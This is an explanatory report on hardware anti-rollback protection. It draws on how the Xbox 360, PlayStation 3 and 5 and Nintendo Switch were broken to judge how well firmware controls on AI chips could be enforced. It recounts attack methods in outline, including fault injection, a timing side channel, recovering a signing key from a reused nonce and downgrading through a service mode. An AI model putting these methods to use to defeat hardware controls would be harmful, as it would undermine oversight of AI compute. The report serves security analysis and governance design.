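# How long hardware anti-rollback has withstood attackers, and what that means for governing AI chips

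## How anti-rollback works and how its survival is measured

Anti-rollback stops a device from running software its maker has withdrawn, or from returning to an earlier recorded state. Makers of games consoles, phones, pay-television cards, graphics cards and server chips have built some form of it into their products, and several proposals for governing AI chips rely on it.

Devices need anti-rollback because a digital signature doesn't show whether a release is current. A maker signs each release of a program with a secret key, and the device uses a matching public key to confirm that the release came from the maker and hasn't been altered since. If someone later finds a flaw in the release, the maker signs a corrected version, but the signature on the flawed version stays valid. Anyone who kept a copy can put it back on the device, pass the signature check and use the flaw. *Not To Be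 Trusted*, an account of flaws in the protected part of Android phones, says that signatures "enable authenticity, they do not enable freshness". The problem is most serious for firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs a chip, because everything else on the device runs on top of it. *RFC 9124*, a 2022 guide to firmware updates from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists old but valid firmware as a separate threat.

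### Secure boot, fuses and the ratchet

Most devices that resist rollback start from secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the maker's signature on the next before running it. No earlier stage can check the first one, so the maker fixes it in the silicon as the boot ROM, which no update can change. The chip also has fuses, bits that start at 0 and that the factory or the device's own software can permanently burn to 1. *Understanding Security*, by the chip designer NVIDIA, describes the boot ROM and the fuses programmed at the factory as the root of trust for the company's car computers. The boot ROM authenticates the next program with a key stored in the fuses, and that program continues the chain of checks.

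Secure boot by itself still accepts old releases. NVIDIA's remedy is a ratchet, a stored minimum version number that can rise but never fall. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* sets out how it works on the Jetson Orin, a family of small computers for robots and similar machines. Each piece of software carries a version number, S, and the hardware holds another, H. At start-up the device compares the two:

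- If S = H, the software loads.
- If S > H, the software loads, and the device burns more fuse bits until H equals S.
- If S < H, start-up stops.

So the device starts only when S is at least H, and each newer release can raise H. S must be in the signed part of the software, because otherwise an attacker could write a higher number on an old release.

A burned fuse cannot be reset, so fuses cannot count in ordinary binary, where going from 01 to 10 turns a 1 back into a 0. The hardware instead counts the burned bits and burns one more for each increase. The Jetson Orin has four groups of 32 bits for this, which allows 128 increases over its life. That is too few to give every program its own counter, so NVIDIA uses the fuses to protect one configuration file, which lists the minimum versions of the programs that load later. In NVIDIA's worked example, the file requires version 3 of the program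 that launches the operating system. When somebody installs version 1, the next start-up halts with a message giving the expected and actual versions.

The fuses for that file are burned only if the company building the product has first burned a separate opt-in fuse. This protection is off by default, so a product can include the complete anti-rollback mechanism and never use it. Anyone able to burn extra fuses could set the minimum version above every existing release and leave the device useless. According to NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, the start-up software on the company's car computers can prevent this by locking the fuses before it hands control to the operating system.

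### Five versions and one flaw

The minimum does not have to rise with every release. The *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* from the CHIPS Alliance, an industry group that develops open chip designs, separates the version of the running release from the minimum stored in the fuses. A release numbered 10 can leave the minimum at 7, so that the operator can return to 7, 8 or 9 if the new release has problems. Keeping the two numbers separate saves fuse bits and guards against raising the minimum by mistake, which nobody can undo.

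Suppose a maker releases five versions of its firmware. Version 3 introduces a flaw that is discovered after release, and version 4 fixes it. Versions 1 to 3 leave the minimum accepted version at 1, version 4 raises it to 4, and version 5 leaves it at 4. An attacker's options then depend on each device's update history.

| History of the device | Stored minimum | Versions that start | Can an attacker use the flaw? |
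|---|---|---|---|
| Updated to version 4 or 5 | 4 | 4, 5 | No |
| Stayed on version 3 | 1 | 1 to 5 | Yes, it is already running |
| Stayed on version 2 | 1 | 1 to 5 | Yes, by installing version 3 |
| Took version 4, but the maker has held back the increase | 1 | 1 to 5 | Yes, by going back to version 3 |

Anti-rollback sets a minimum version, which is 4 on the updated device. The device therefore rejects versions 1 and 2 as well as version 3, although only version 3 had the flaw. An owner who dislikes version 5 can still return to version 4.

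Nothing changes on devices that never update. The ratchet also allows the device on version 2 to move to version 3, because that is an upgrade. Petrie (2024) notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that one flawed release therefore stays usable indefinitely on every AI chip last updated before that release. The IETF's solution for devices that have been offline for a long time is to give each update an expiry date, which works only if the device has a clock that the attacker cannot set back.

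A maker may deliberately delay raising the minimum version, as in the table's last row. *MID-030*, part of a catalogue of defences kept by the American research organisation MITRE, describes two ways to raise it. The device can raise the minimum automatically once a new version has started successfully, which leaves no gap in protection but no way back if the release is faulty. Or the device can wait for a signed command from the maker, sent once the release has proved reliable. The old version still works until that command arrives, and an attacker may try to block it.

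### Counters against replay, and approval by a server

A version ratchet works well for events that happen a few dozen times in a product's life, but poorly for a record that changes often, such as a log of used licences or the number of times someone has wiped a phone. Such records are vulnerable to replay, in which an attacker presents an old but once valid message, licence or memory state as current. Encrypting or signing the record does not prevent this, because the attacker can copy the whole record, let the device change it, and later put the copy back with its signature intact.

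A counter that the attacker cannot wind back, stored somewhere with more room than fuses, prevents this. Many phones use a replay-protected memory block, a reserved area of the storage chip described in *Keyless Entry* (Fukami and Buurke, 2025). The storage chip and the phone's processor share a secret key, programmed once. Anyone may read the area, but the chip accepts a write only with a code computed from that key. A phone can add one to the counter each time it erases itself, and mix the counter's value into the key that decrypts the user's files. If a thief copies the storage, triggers the erasure by guessing too many passwords and then restores the copy, the counter will have increased, so the phone will derive a different key and the files will stay unreadable.

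Apple relies heavily on a server instead. According to Apple's *Secure software updates*, a device starting an update sends Apple cryptographic fingerprints of the software it is about to install, its unique chip number, and a new random value. The server checks that Apple still permits that version, adds the chip number and signs the result. At start-up, the device confirms that the signature matches both the software and the chip. The chip number prevents an approval for one phone from working on another, and the random value prevents an attacker from saving the server's response and reusing it later. To withdraw a version, Apple stops signing it. This uses up no fuses and can block a single bad release, but every update needs a connection to Apple, and withdrawing a version does not by itself remove it from phones already running it.

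Azure Sphere, Microsoft's platform for connected devices, combines these methods. *How Azure Sphere prevents rollback attacks* (PennyO, 2020) explains that Microsoft burns fuses only when necessary, because the chip has few of them, and that a server also checks each device every 24 hours. For this check, the device must supply an attestation, a statement signed by the chip about its identity and the software it runs. If the software is genuine but Microsoft no longer trusts it, the device receives a certificate that only lets it fetch an update, and it cannot connect to other services until it installs the update.

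### What has to hold

All of these schemes depend on sound boot code, signing keys that stay secret, a counter that nobody can reset, and updates that reach the device.

Boot code is the hardest of these to fix later, because a flaw in the boot ROM lasts as long as the chip. Even flawless code can fail under fault injection, in which an attacker physically disturbs the chip, for example through its power supply or with an electromagnetic pulse, to cause an error. If the chip skips one instruction at the wrong moment, it may skip the comparison of version numbers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how to build rules into AI chips, says that firmware behind secure boot is harder to bypass than ordinary software but not fully resistant to physical attack.

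An attacker who has the maker's signing key can get around anti-rollback without breaking the mechanism itself. MITRE points out that a maker can return to an old version by reissuing it under a new number, and anyone who obtains the maker's key can do the same. An attacker can also do this without copying the key. In the IETF's example, the attacker takes over the server that requests signatures, while the key stays locked in secure hardware. Approval by a server depends on the server's own signing key in the same way.

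Counters fail often enough that MITRE's list of common weaknesses has an entry, *CWE-1328*, for hardware version numbers that an attacker can change. Fukami and Buurke, working from a forensic laboratory, showed that a physical attack can do this even when the design is good on paper. They tested the replay-protected memory of three storage chips from one major manufacturer and overwrote it on two of them, without the key and with commercially available equipment. Each chip had to go into a laboratory rig, so the result is more relevant to a single seized phone than to a warehouse of phones.

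The last assumption may be the one that fails most often. In *Spill the TeA*, Busch, Mao and Payer collected 1,330 firmware packages from the five most common Android phone makers and examined the small signed programs that handle passwords, payments and encryption keys. Starting from 37 known flaws, they found 2,582 cases in which a phone could be exposed to a flawed old program, and 265 of those remained on the latest firmware. Attackers did not need to defeat a counter in these cases, because the makers had fixed the flaw without raising the minimum version. Busch and colleagues also found that raising the counter can help attackers, because makers tended to raise it for severe flaws. An increase on one model therefore revealed which program to examine on the models still without one. Attackers can also interfere with delivery, so that a device keeps receiving the same old files and cannot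 tell that newer ones exist. The Update Framework, an open design for secure software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

### Why firmware rules for AI chips depend on this

If a regulator wants AI chips to stop working without a current licence, and the maker delivers that rule as a firmware update, an owner can avoid the rule by going back to the previous firmware, which still has a valid signature. Petrie's design therefore needs rollback protection, and preferably attestation that the protection has taken effect on each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes rollback protection as critical to any firmware rules that change over time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the firmware must be present continuously, since an owner could otherwise install it for inspections and remove it afterwards. *International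 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that a state could delay an update until its rivals had installed theirs, which even perfect rollback protection would not prevent. Some chips already have rollback protection. Petrie cites NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, a data-centre AI chip, which lists secure boot with rollback protection. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on systems of that generation when they run in NVIDIA's secure mode. These documents don't show how long the protection would last against an owner determined to remove it, but older products that have faced such owners for years give some idea.

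### Timing a break

Each product's survival time starts at first sale, when outsiders can buy samples and take them apart. It can end at any of three events.

The first public break is the earliest published demonstration that someone can defeat the protection on a product as sold. Unproven claims do not count, and neither do breaks that work only on a developer's unit with the protections off. A scalable break is one that people can repeat on many devices at low cost per device. It may follow the first break by years or never come. Petrie ranks scalable breaks as the greatest danger for AI chips, because an attack that needs delicate work on every chip is much harder to apply to thousands of them.

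Repair is the date on which the maker fixes the flaw. Busch and colleagues trace a flaw from its introduction through its discovery, its public disclosure, the release of a fix and the patching of all devices, to the point where devices reject the old version. Attackers can use the old version until that last point, so the release date of a patch can make a repair look quicker than it was. If the flaw is in the boot ROM, the maker can fix it in new units but not in those already sold.

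The date a break became public sets only an upper limit on how long the protection held, because the break was discovered earlier, and the gap can be long. Researchers often give the maker time to prepare a fix, criminals sell access quietly, and an intelligence service has every reason to keep a break secret. If the first public break came five years after sale, the protection held for at most five years and may have held for only one.

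If a console has been on sale for nine years without a public break, its survival time is at least nine years, but the exact figure is unknown. Statisticians call such a case censored. Suppose two consoles were publicly broken after two and four years, and a third is still unbroken after nine. Leaving out the third gives an average of three years, which is too low because it excludes the console that lasted longest. Treating the third as if it broke today gives an average of five years, which is still too low. The median is four years however long the third console lasts, because it has already outlasted the other two.

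Even then, the nine years measure only the time without a public break. Someone may already have a private one, and a product can stay unbroken just because few people care to attack it.

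## Xbox 360: fuses that record each update

Microsoft began selling the Xbox 360 games console in the United States on 22 November 2005, and it attracted many attackers. Console makers profit mainly from games and developers' licences, so they want to control which software their machines run. According to *Stratégies de défense et d'attaque* (Benadjila and Renard, 2015), the first PlayStation faced mass counterfeiting, while the Xbox 360 mostly faced skilled hobbyists who wanted to run Linux, a free operating system, and their own programs. Benadjila and Renard, who worked for the French cybersecurity agency, rate the console as a hardened system, years ahead of what some other industries had adopted.

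By May 2006, people who only wanted free games could play copied discs by replacing the software in the disc drive, which was easier than attacking secure boot or anti-rollback. The main processor still refused unsigned programs, so the drive hack did not defeat either protection, though it probably drew some attackers away from them.

### Two counters and a key

Microsoft had learned from its first console, the 2001 Xbox. In *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft*, Andrew Huang (2007) recalls warning the company before publishing a way to break its security. Microsoft didn't respond, and Huang thought it could not have fixed the problem anyway, because every unit had the same key and code. For the Xbox 360, Microsoft moved the security functions inside the main processor and gave each console its own key.

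The processor, which IBM designed with Microsoft, has 768 fuse bits. Free60's *Understanding the Xbox 360's Fusesets*, a guide from a hobbyist project that brought Linux to the console, describes what they store. Some record whether the console is a retail unit or a developer's. Others hold a key unique to each console, so learning one console's key does not unlock another. The rest form two counters, one for the bootloader (an early start-up program that Microsoft can replace) and one for the system software, with room for about 80 updates. DeBusschere and McCambridge (2012) give the same layout in *Modern Game Console Exploitation* and note that the PlayStation 3 had no such fuses, which made it easier to downgrade.

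Each installed update has a count, and the console starts only if it matches the number of burned fuses. This is stricter than the check on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin, which also accepts higher numbers. Microsoft first planned to burn a fuse only when an update fixed a critical flaw, but later decided to burn one with every update. As a result, owners could no longer go back even one release, while the CHIPS Alliance's design deliberately allows them to.

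The bootloader's counter was stronger than the system software's. Microsoft's signature covered the bootloader's count, so nobody else could change it. Only the console's own key protected the system software's count, so anyone who learned that key could rewrite the count to match the fuses and start an older release.

While the console runs, a small program called the hypervisor restricts all other software, including games, which had full control of the machine on the first Xbox. The hypervisor allows only code signed by Microsoft to run, makes that code read-only, and keeps it encrypted in memory under a key that changes at every start. Somebody who taps the memory chips therefore can't read the code or reuse a copy of it after a restart.

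Hobbyists published five important breaks of this system over 19 years.

| Public break | Time since launch | Consoles exposed | What an attacker needed | What closed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor flaw, December 2006 | 13 months | Those on either of two releases from late 2006 | A modified disc drive and game disc | An update in January 2007 |
| Timing weakness, August 2007 | 21 months | Most of those made before December 2007 | Custom electronics and an opened console | An update in early 2008 |
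| Second route back to the flawed releases, November 2009 | 4 years | Those made before August 2009 and not updated since | Soldering, and equipment to rewrite the storage chip | An update in August 2009, before publication |
| Fault injection, August 2011 | 5 years 9 months | Almost all | Soldering and a cheap programmable chip | New circuit boards only |
| Software-only break, February 2025 | 19 years 3 months | All models on the final release | A USB stick and free software | Nothing by October 2025 |

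### A flaw that was current for 70 days

The first break exploited a flaw introduced by an update. *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007) traces the flaw to the release of 31 October 2006, in which the hypervisor did not fully check requests from other software. Someone with physical access to the console could bypass code signing and run any program, according to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2007-1220 Detail*).

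The discoverers had a working attack by 16 November, 16 days after the release. They demonstrated it publicly on 30 December and gave Microsoft the details on 3 January 2007. Microsoft issued a fix six days later, on 9 January, and the discoverers published in full on 28 February. By the date of the demonstration, the console had withstood attack for 13 months, but the flawed code was only two months old. A console still on its original software did not have the flaw, though its owner could introduce it by updating to one of the two releases that contained it.

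Microsoft then began to burn fuses. According to Free60, the first burn came with update 4598, which moved consoles off the flawed releases. The discoverers' advisory lists 4552 as the first repaired release. If both are right, Microsoft repaired the flaw slightly before it began burning fuses, and for a short time a repaired console could still return to a flawed release.

Huang presented the work at Microsoft together with Felix Domke, who had found the flaw, and many hobbyists accused them of selling out. Huang replied that an unannounced release would have gained them a few days at most, because Microsoft would have reverse-engineered the attack and issued a patch. Anyone who wanted both online play and homemade software would still have needed two consoles. Domke also said that the group had stayed anonymous to avoid being sued, and that working with Microsoft let them speak openly.

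### The race to get back

After Microsoft fixed the flaw, attackers needed a way to return an updated console to one of the two releases that contained it, and the company accidentally helped them do this.

In the summer of 2007 hobbyists found a start-up mode left over from the factory. It ignored all updates and ran the 2005 software, which did not have the flaw and could not play games, so the discovery was of little use. Microsoft restricted the mode anyway, by requiring the console's unique key. But the same change allowed anyone who had the key to load any release, regardless of the fuses. DeBusschere and McCambridge call this exemption the real security mistake. Microsoft had assumed that nobody could get the key, and for a while that looked safe, because an attacker needed the flawed release to read the key and could not load that release without it.

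The timing weakness published in August 2007 broke this circle by letting attackers return to the flawed release and get the key from there. When the console checked a 16-byte code, the time it took revealed how much of a guess was correct. Attackers could therefore test each byte separately, which took at most 16 × 256, or 4,096, guesses, instead of searching all 256^16 (about 3 × 10^38) possible codes. A machine that restarted the console automatically could feasibly make that many guesses.

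The attackers left the fuses unchanged and forged the record that the console compared with them. Engadget's *eFuse blown, 360 homebrew now possible* (2007) wrongly reported that a group of modders had altered one of the fuses. It also noted that a downgraded console could no longer connect to Xbox Live, Microsoft's online gaming service. In early 2008 Microsoft replaced the comparison with one that did not leak its progress. Despite the attack, Domke and a fellow hobbyist, Michael Steil, called the design probably the most sophisticated security system in any games console so far, in the announcement of their December 2007 talk, *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* (Steil and Domke, 2007).

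The repair changed so little of the bootloader that hobbyists adapted the old bypass to the new version. On 11 August 2009, while the Free60 project was still preparing its attack for release, Microsoft released an update that overwrote the bootloader. Domke and Steil (2009), in *Dangerous Xbox 360 Update Killing Homebrew*, urged owners to refuse it. They warned that about one bootloader update in a thousand fails and leaves the device beyond repair, which would put tens of thousands of consoles at risk. DeBusschere and McCambridge later reported this as the update's actual failure rate, but Domke and Steil had taken the figure from other systems and had a reason to discourage updating. Still, any maker that replaces start-up code on devices already sold risks leaving some of them beyond repair.

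The update also burned a fuse in the stronger counter, the one that Microsoft's signature covers, so knowing the console's own key was no longer enough to return to an earlier version. The new start-up code also checked for the cryptographic fingerprints of the two flawed releases and blocked them, whatever version number they carried. Microsoft combined this check with the ratchet, which cannot single out individual releases.

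The attack released in November worked only on consoles that had missed the August update. *Xbox 360 Fully Hacked for Homebrew* (Pavlacka, 2009) reported it just after Microsoft had banned many modified consoles, by some counts a million, from Xbox Live. The supply of vulnerable consoles could only shrink as they were thrown away, bought up, or updated by new games and online play. In *Doing that SMC hack* (2010), an owner describes setting aside a spare console in May 2010, before that happened to the remaining ones. In *Breaking the console*, on sergioprado.blog, the engineer Sergio Prado attributes the 2009 break to weak rollback protection, an exposed debugging connection, and a helper chip whose software the console never verified.

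From January 2007 to August 2011, every published way of running unsigned code on an Xbox 360 depended on one flaw, in releases that had been current for 70 days. According to the public record, a console that took each update promptly was exposed only once in that time, from August 2007 to early 2008. DeBusschere and McCambridge credit the fuses with making it very hard for the flaw to spread after Microsoft patched it. But they consider the internet more effective protection, because it delivered repairs quickly and made owners choose between a hacked console and playing online. The fuses made it hard for owners who had updated to return to an older release.

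### When the check itself goes wrong

In August 2011, a hobbyist known as GliGli broke the console's security without needing the old flaw. The attack used fault injection to disturb the processor while it checked the next piece of start-up code, so that altered code passed as genuine. Hackaday's *run unsigned code on any xbox* (2011) reported that the method succeeded about a quarter of the time and could take a few minutes to start the console. The low success rate was little more than a nuisance, because the console could keep trying.

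The fuses did not help here because the error occurred in the processor that has to check the fuse count. On the slimmer consoles that Microsoft had sold since 2010, the attacked stage didn't check the revocation fuses. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, GliGli's own account, concludes from this that no update could fix the weakness. It also quotes Domke's view that Microsoft had built the console to be secure against software attacks but not against certain hardware ones.

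The attack was much cheaper than people had expected. According to DeBusschere and McCambridge, hobbyists had discussed fault injection since 2007, but most thought it would need expensive equipment or that nobody could get the timing right. GliGli turned to it in the autumn of 2010, after about eight months of work on the console, and succeeded roughly a month after the first attempt. The break existed for most of a year before it became public. Part of the console's long resistance seems to have come from these mistaken beliefs.

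Microsoft's later updates made the attack less reliable, but hobbyists adapted to each one. Businesses sold ready-made chips and installation kits, and by 2021 one version needed no added chip, only two soldered wires. Somebody still had to open every console, so the attack never spread as easily as a download, but the cost per console kept falling while the hardware in people's homes stayed the same. About three years after the attack was published, Microsoft blocked it with a new circuit board, which protected only consoles built from then on. Microsoft made a more thorough redesign for its next console, the Xbox One.

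GliGli had also written that the hypervisor was small enough to inspect and that its newer versions apparently had no usable flaw. That judgement stood for more than 13 years, until a researcher called Grimdoomer released a software-only attack in February 2025. Free60's *Bad Update Hack* lists it as working on every Xbox 360 model, including the late ones whose circuit boards resist fault injection, and it can start from a manipulated saved game. Because it needs no soldering, it is the most scalable of the five breaks, although it arrived long after the console's commercial life.

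In icode4.coffee's *Hacking the Xbox 360 Hypervisor Part 2*, Grimdoomer describes reviewing the requests that other software can make to the hypervisor and finding none that would help attack it. Small Microsoft-signed programs that the hypervisor loads and runs looked like a better target, because they do unusual jobs and typically take in data from less privileged software. The fuses do not stop the resulting attack, because it works on the newest release and so requires no downgrade. Burning another fuse would not help until Microsoft issued a fixed release, and on 1 October 2025 the latest release was still the vulnerable one from November 2019.

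## PlayStation 3 and 5: the loss of secret keys

None of the five Xbox 360 breaks gave anyone Microsoft's signing key. Sony did lose a signing key for the PlayStation 3, which went on sale in Japan on 11 November 2006. On 29 December 2010, a hobbyist group called fail0verflow announced at a hacker conference in Berlin that it could calculate the key from Sony's signatures. Sony had sold over 35 million of the consoles by then, according to the talk's programme entry (bushing, marcan and sven, 2010).

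### Parts that Sony could update but not withdraw

The PlayStation 3 had a long secure boot chain, a hypervisor and separate keys for each console. One core of its processor could run in isolation, with memory the other cores could not read, and Sony used it to decrypt and check programs before they ran. *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), the slides for a talk, lists eleven programs in the boot chain. For each program, it gives whether Sony could update it, according to the company's own specification, and whether Sony could revoke old versions so that consoles would refuse them.

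| Part of the chain | Could Sony update it? | Could Sony revoke old versions? |
|---|---|---|
| The two loaders at the root of the chain | No | No |
| The hypervisor, the program that starts it, and most of the other loaders | Yes | No |
| The kernel (the core of the operating system), the game loader, a security module and the games | Yes | Yes |

The middle row shows a gap in anti-rollback. Sony could release a fixed hypervisor, but a console would still accept the flawed one. The PlayStation 3 also lacked the fuses that the Xbox 360 used to count its updates.

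For three years this hardly mattered, because nobody had published a serious break, but then several came within a year. Early in 2010 George Hotz used fault injection on the console's memory to gain access to the hypervisor. His attack started from Linux, which Sony had allowed owners to install since launch, and on 1 April Sony released an update that removed Linux. In August an Australian retailer announced a USB device that exploited a software flaw and let people play copied games. The device took over only the kernel, not the hypervisor or the isolated core, but that was enough because the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, unlike the Xbox 360's, did not require code to be signed.

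Sony fixed the flaw, and owners who had installed the fix wanted to go back to the older firmware. They did this through a service mode meant for repair centres. A special USB device opened this mode by presenting a code computed from a secret key, which was also stored in the consoles. Attackers extracted the key and used a leaked service program to install the older firmware. So attackers could return a PlayStation 3 to withdrawn firmware before anyone had Sony's signing key.

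### One number for every signature

Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010) reported that Sony's last fix had forced hobbyists to install older firmware before they could run their own programs. According to the article, the key from the December talk would make this downgrading unnecessary, because hobbyists could sign their programs themselves.

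The group succeeded in two steps, first obtaining decryption keys. Sony had added a list of revoked programs to block them, but some of its loaders read the list without properly checking its length. This flaw gave attackers control of code running in the isolated core. The keys that the group extracted from the core decrypted the program files, including, it seems, the signatures inside them.

Sony made a much worse mistake in those signatures. Its signing method combines the private key with a second number, which the signer must choose at random, keep secret and never use again. Sony used the same number every time. One signature gives an outsider an equation with two unknowns, the key and the number, so it has no single solution. A second signature made with a fresh number would add an equation but also another unknown. Because Sony reused the number, two signatures gave two equations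 with the same two unknowns, which ordinary algebra could solve for the key. One of the speakers, marcan, wrote in the reader discussion of samzenpus's *Playstation 3 Code Signing Cracked For Good* (2010) that the computation takes milliseconds.

According to marcan, the console's code for checking signatures was fine, and the error lay entirely in the software Sony used to produce them. Comparing two signatures would have revealed the error, because reusing the number makes part of the signature the same in both. Testing consoles would not have revealed it, since every signature passed.

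The group demonstrated the method, and Hotz published a key. SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) reported on 3 January that anyone with this root key could make any code appear to come from Sony. The key belonged to one of the two loaders that Sony could neither update nor revoke. Sony sued Hotz and later settled, but by then anyone could copy the key.

### Why a version check cannot survive this

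A ratchet relies on the signature to ensure that only the maker can set a release's version number. Suppose a device has a minimum version of 4, and an attacker with the signing key wants to install version 3, which has a flaw. The attacker changes the 3 to a 5 and signs the result. The device finds a valid signature and a version number above the minimum, so it runs the flawed software. The fuses still work, but the attacker can get any release past them this way.

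The attacker would have little reason to relabel old releases, though, because they could also write new software with none of the maker's restrictions and give it any version number. A very high number could even make the device reject the maker's next real update.

Once an attacker has the signing key, blocking particular releases by their fingerprints, as Microsoft did in August 2009, doesn't help much either, because the attacker can sign endless variants. A list of permitted releases would still work if the attacker cannot replace the program that checks it. Requiring approval from a server that signs with a different key, as Apple's does, would also work. A regulator that signed licences for AI chips would face the same problem if its key leaked.

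### Did Linux keep attackers away?

Hotz's attack on the PlayStation 3 came a little over three years after the console's launch, and the USB device came after three years and nine months. The commonly cited figure of four years runs to the December 2010 talk. Even three years was a long time for a console of that period, but fail0verflow gave Sony's engineers little credit for it.

The group argued that the people able to break a console mostly want to run Linux and their own programs on it, and that piracy follows from their work. PlayStation 3 owners could already run Linux, so these people left the console alone. Sony launched a slimmer model without Linux in September 2009 and removed Linux from the older model in April 2010. bushing and colleagues therefore counted 12 months of real resistance instead of four years. In the online discussion, marcan added that of the people marcan knew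 who had been trying to hack the console before Sony withdrew Linux, none went on to do anything notable.

The order of events fits this argument reasonably well. The USB device appeared about a year after the slim model and less than five months after the April update. But Hotz's attack came before that update, so the slim model might have provoked it but the update can't have. Attacks also influenced Sony, which removed Linux after people had used it to attack the console. Linux may have made people less eager to break the PlayStation 3 while giving anyone who still wanted to a convenient place to start.

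Attackers had other motives all along. The USB device was a commercial product whose main attraction was free games, and its sellers could have wanted that market in 2006 as much as in 2010. One reader in the same discussion pointed out that Linux users also had a reason to attack, because Sony's hypervisor denied them full use of the graphics chip. This reader thought the console had lasted because its outer defences were good and attacks through saved games and disc drives, which had worked on other consoles, failed on it.

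Another, simpler reason the breaks came close together is that each one made the next easier. Hotz's attack exposed the hypervisor, the USB device let many more people run their own code, and that code helped them study the isolated core. After the first break, the rest might have followed quickly whether or not Linux was available.

The argument rests mainly on what people who were angry with Sony said about others they knew. It seems plausible that skilled attackers gave the console less attention before late 2009, but we cannot tell from one console how long it would have lasted without Linux. The quiet years are therefore weak evidence that its protections were strong. Sony's reuse of the number was a fatal mistake whether or not anyone was looking for it.

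### What an update could repair

Sony could fix individual software flaws, and it fixed the one behind the USB device. It could also stop reusing the number and sign future software with a new key, which marcan thought outsiders would be unable to calculate. But marcan expected Sony to gain little from this, for two reasons.

Owners could still downgrade to firmware that trusted the old key. Also, because a console has to decrypt any program it runs, an attacker who controls the kernel can get the isolated core to decrypt new releases without learning the keys. New software would therefore not stay secret for long.

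Rejecting the old key would also have blocked games that Sony had already sold. They carried signatures made with the compromised system, and Sony could not re-sign discs that customers owned. It would have needed a way to recognise each of those games while refusing everything else signed with the same key.

Sony could not update the two root loaders in consoles it had already sold and could change them only in new ones, so the published key remained useful on the older consoles. According to sergioprado.blog, the key was hard to revoke because Sony had built it into the console's root of trust. marcan considered the Xbox 360's design much better, partly because Microsoft could revoke old software more effectively.

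### PlayStation 5: keys that decrypt

Sony launched the PlayStation 5 on 12 November 2020. Just under a year later, fail0verflow announced that it had obtained all of the console's symmetric root keys, including one unique to each console. A symmetric key can both encrypt and decrypt data. Video Games Chronicle's *Hacking group claims to have hit a major PS5 milestone* quotes the group as saying that the keys could be extracted with software alone. In the same few days, the Google security engineer Andy Nguyen showed a developers' menu running on an ordinary PlayStation 5. Neither fail0verflow nor Nguyen published the method they used.

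These keys did a different job from the ones lost in 2010. *Security Highlight* (2022), from the electronics testing company Keysight, explains that they only keep the firmware confidential. The key that signs the firmware remained secret, so nobody could use the discovery to pass off new software as Sony's.

| Kind of key | Location | What a thief can do with it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decryption key | Every device | Read the firmware and look for flaws | PlayStation 5, 2021 |
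| Shared authentication key, which both makes and checks a code | Every device, and the maker | Forge whatever the key authenticates | PlayStation 3 service mode, 2010 |
| Private signing key | The maker only | Sign any software under any version number | PlayStation 3, December 2010 |

Losing a symmetric key can do harm, as the middle row shows. Another example is the Xbox 360's own key, which let attackers forge the console's update record.

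Where a key is kept also affects how avoidable its loss is. A device must contain a decryption key to use it, and the attacker owns the device. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, doubted that anyone could make a computer hack-proof when it is in the hackers' hands, and recalled a 1999 paper he wrote with Adam Shostack about smart cards that must hide secrets from the people carrying them. A signing key never has to leave the manufacturer. Sony lost the PlayStation 3's signing key through a faulty signing process, and a correct one would have kept the key safe even after attackers had read everything in the console.

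Reading the firmware still helps an attacker. Keysight estimated that the PlayStation 5's firmware has about 50 million lines of code. By a rule of thumb of one security flaw per thousand lines, it would contain some 50,000 flaws, although attackers could exploit only a few of them. The figure is very rough, but Keysight expected more discoveries because searching readable code is much quicker than testing a sealed product from outside.

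Reports of a deeper leak appeared around the turn of 2026. Notebookcheck dated it to 31 December 2025 and said the keys came from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* called the leak alleged and added "assuming they are valid". Both relied on the same blog, and Sony had made no statement, so the leak is unconfirmed. If the keys are genuine, they would help attackers decrypt and study the console's early start-up code, and Sony could replace them only in newly made chips. Tom's Hardware noted that the keys would not unlock a console by themselves.

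The large PlayStation 5 break of 2026, Relapse, combines two software flaws, one in the web browser and one in the kernel. Hobbyists released it in late September. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that it unlocks a console in under a minute, and that most consoles then in shops had vulnerable firmware. *PS5 et PS5 Pro* (Aymeric, 2026) lists the affected firmware versions as 7.00 to 13.60. Version 14.00, also released in September, was immune.

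So the firmware version still mattered on the PlayStation 5, though it had not mattered to someone holding the PlayStation 3's signing key. Frank (2026) reports in *PS5-Jailbreak oder PSN?* that by mid-October Sony was refusing online access to consoles without version 14.10. Owners had to choose between playing online and keeping firmware they could unlock, because an updated console cannot simply go back to an older version. Hobbyists also released a way past the hypervisor that month, again for particular versions.

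Attackers kept up with Sony's updates for at least a while. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) describes how Sony released version 14.20 on 21 October after reports that someone had cracked 14.10. Within hours, a hobbyist claimed to have partly broken the new version, and could run code with an ordinary program's privileges but not control the whole console.

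## Nintendo Switch: a flaw in unchangeable boot code

Nintendo began selling the Switch, a games console with Nvidia's Tegra X1 as its main chip, on 3 March 2017. Like the Xbox 360, the Switch uses fuses to count its updates. But the chip's boot ROM had a flaw, and in April 2018 hobbyists published ways to exploit it. By then Nintendo had sold almost 18 million consoles, and no update could fix the flaw in them.

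### How the Switch counts updates

Each release of the Switch's system software requires a particular number of burned fuses. The bootloader, which runs after the boot ROM, compares that number with the console's count, according to *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, an article from spring 2018. As on the Jetson Orin, it burns any missing fuses for a newer release and refuses an older one that requires fewer. For example, a console last updated to version 9.0.1 has 11 burned fuses, so it refuses any release that requires fewer than 11.

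| System software | Burned fuses it expects | Result on a console with 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1.0 | 10 | Does not start |
| 9.0.0 and 9.0.1 | 11 | Starts |
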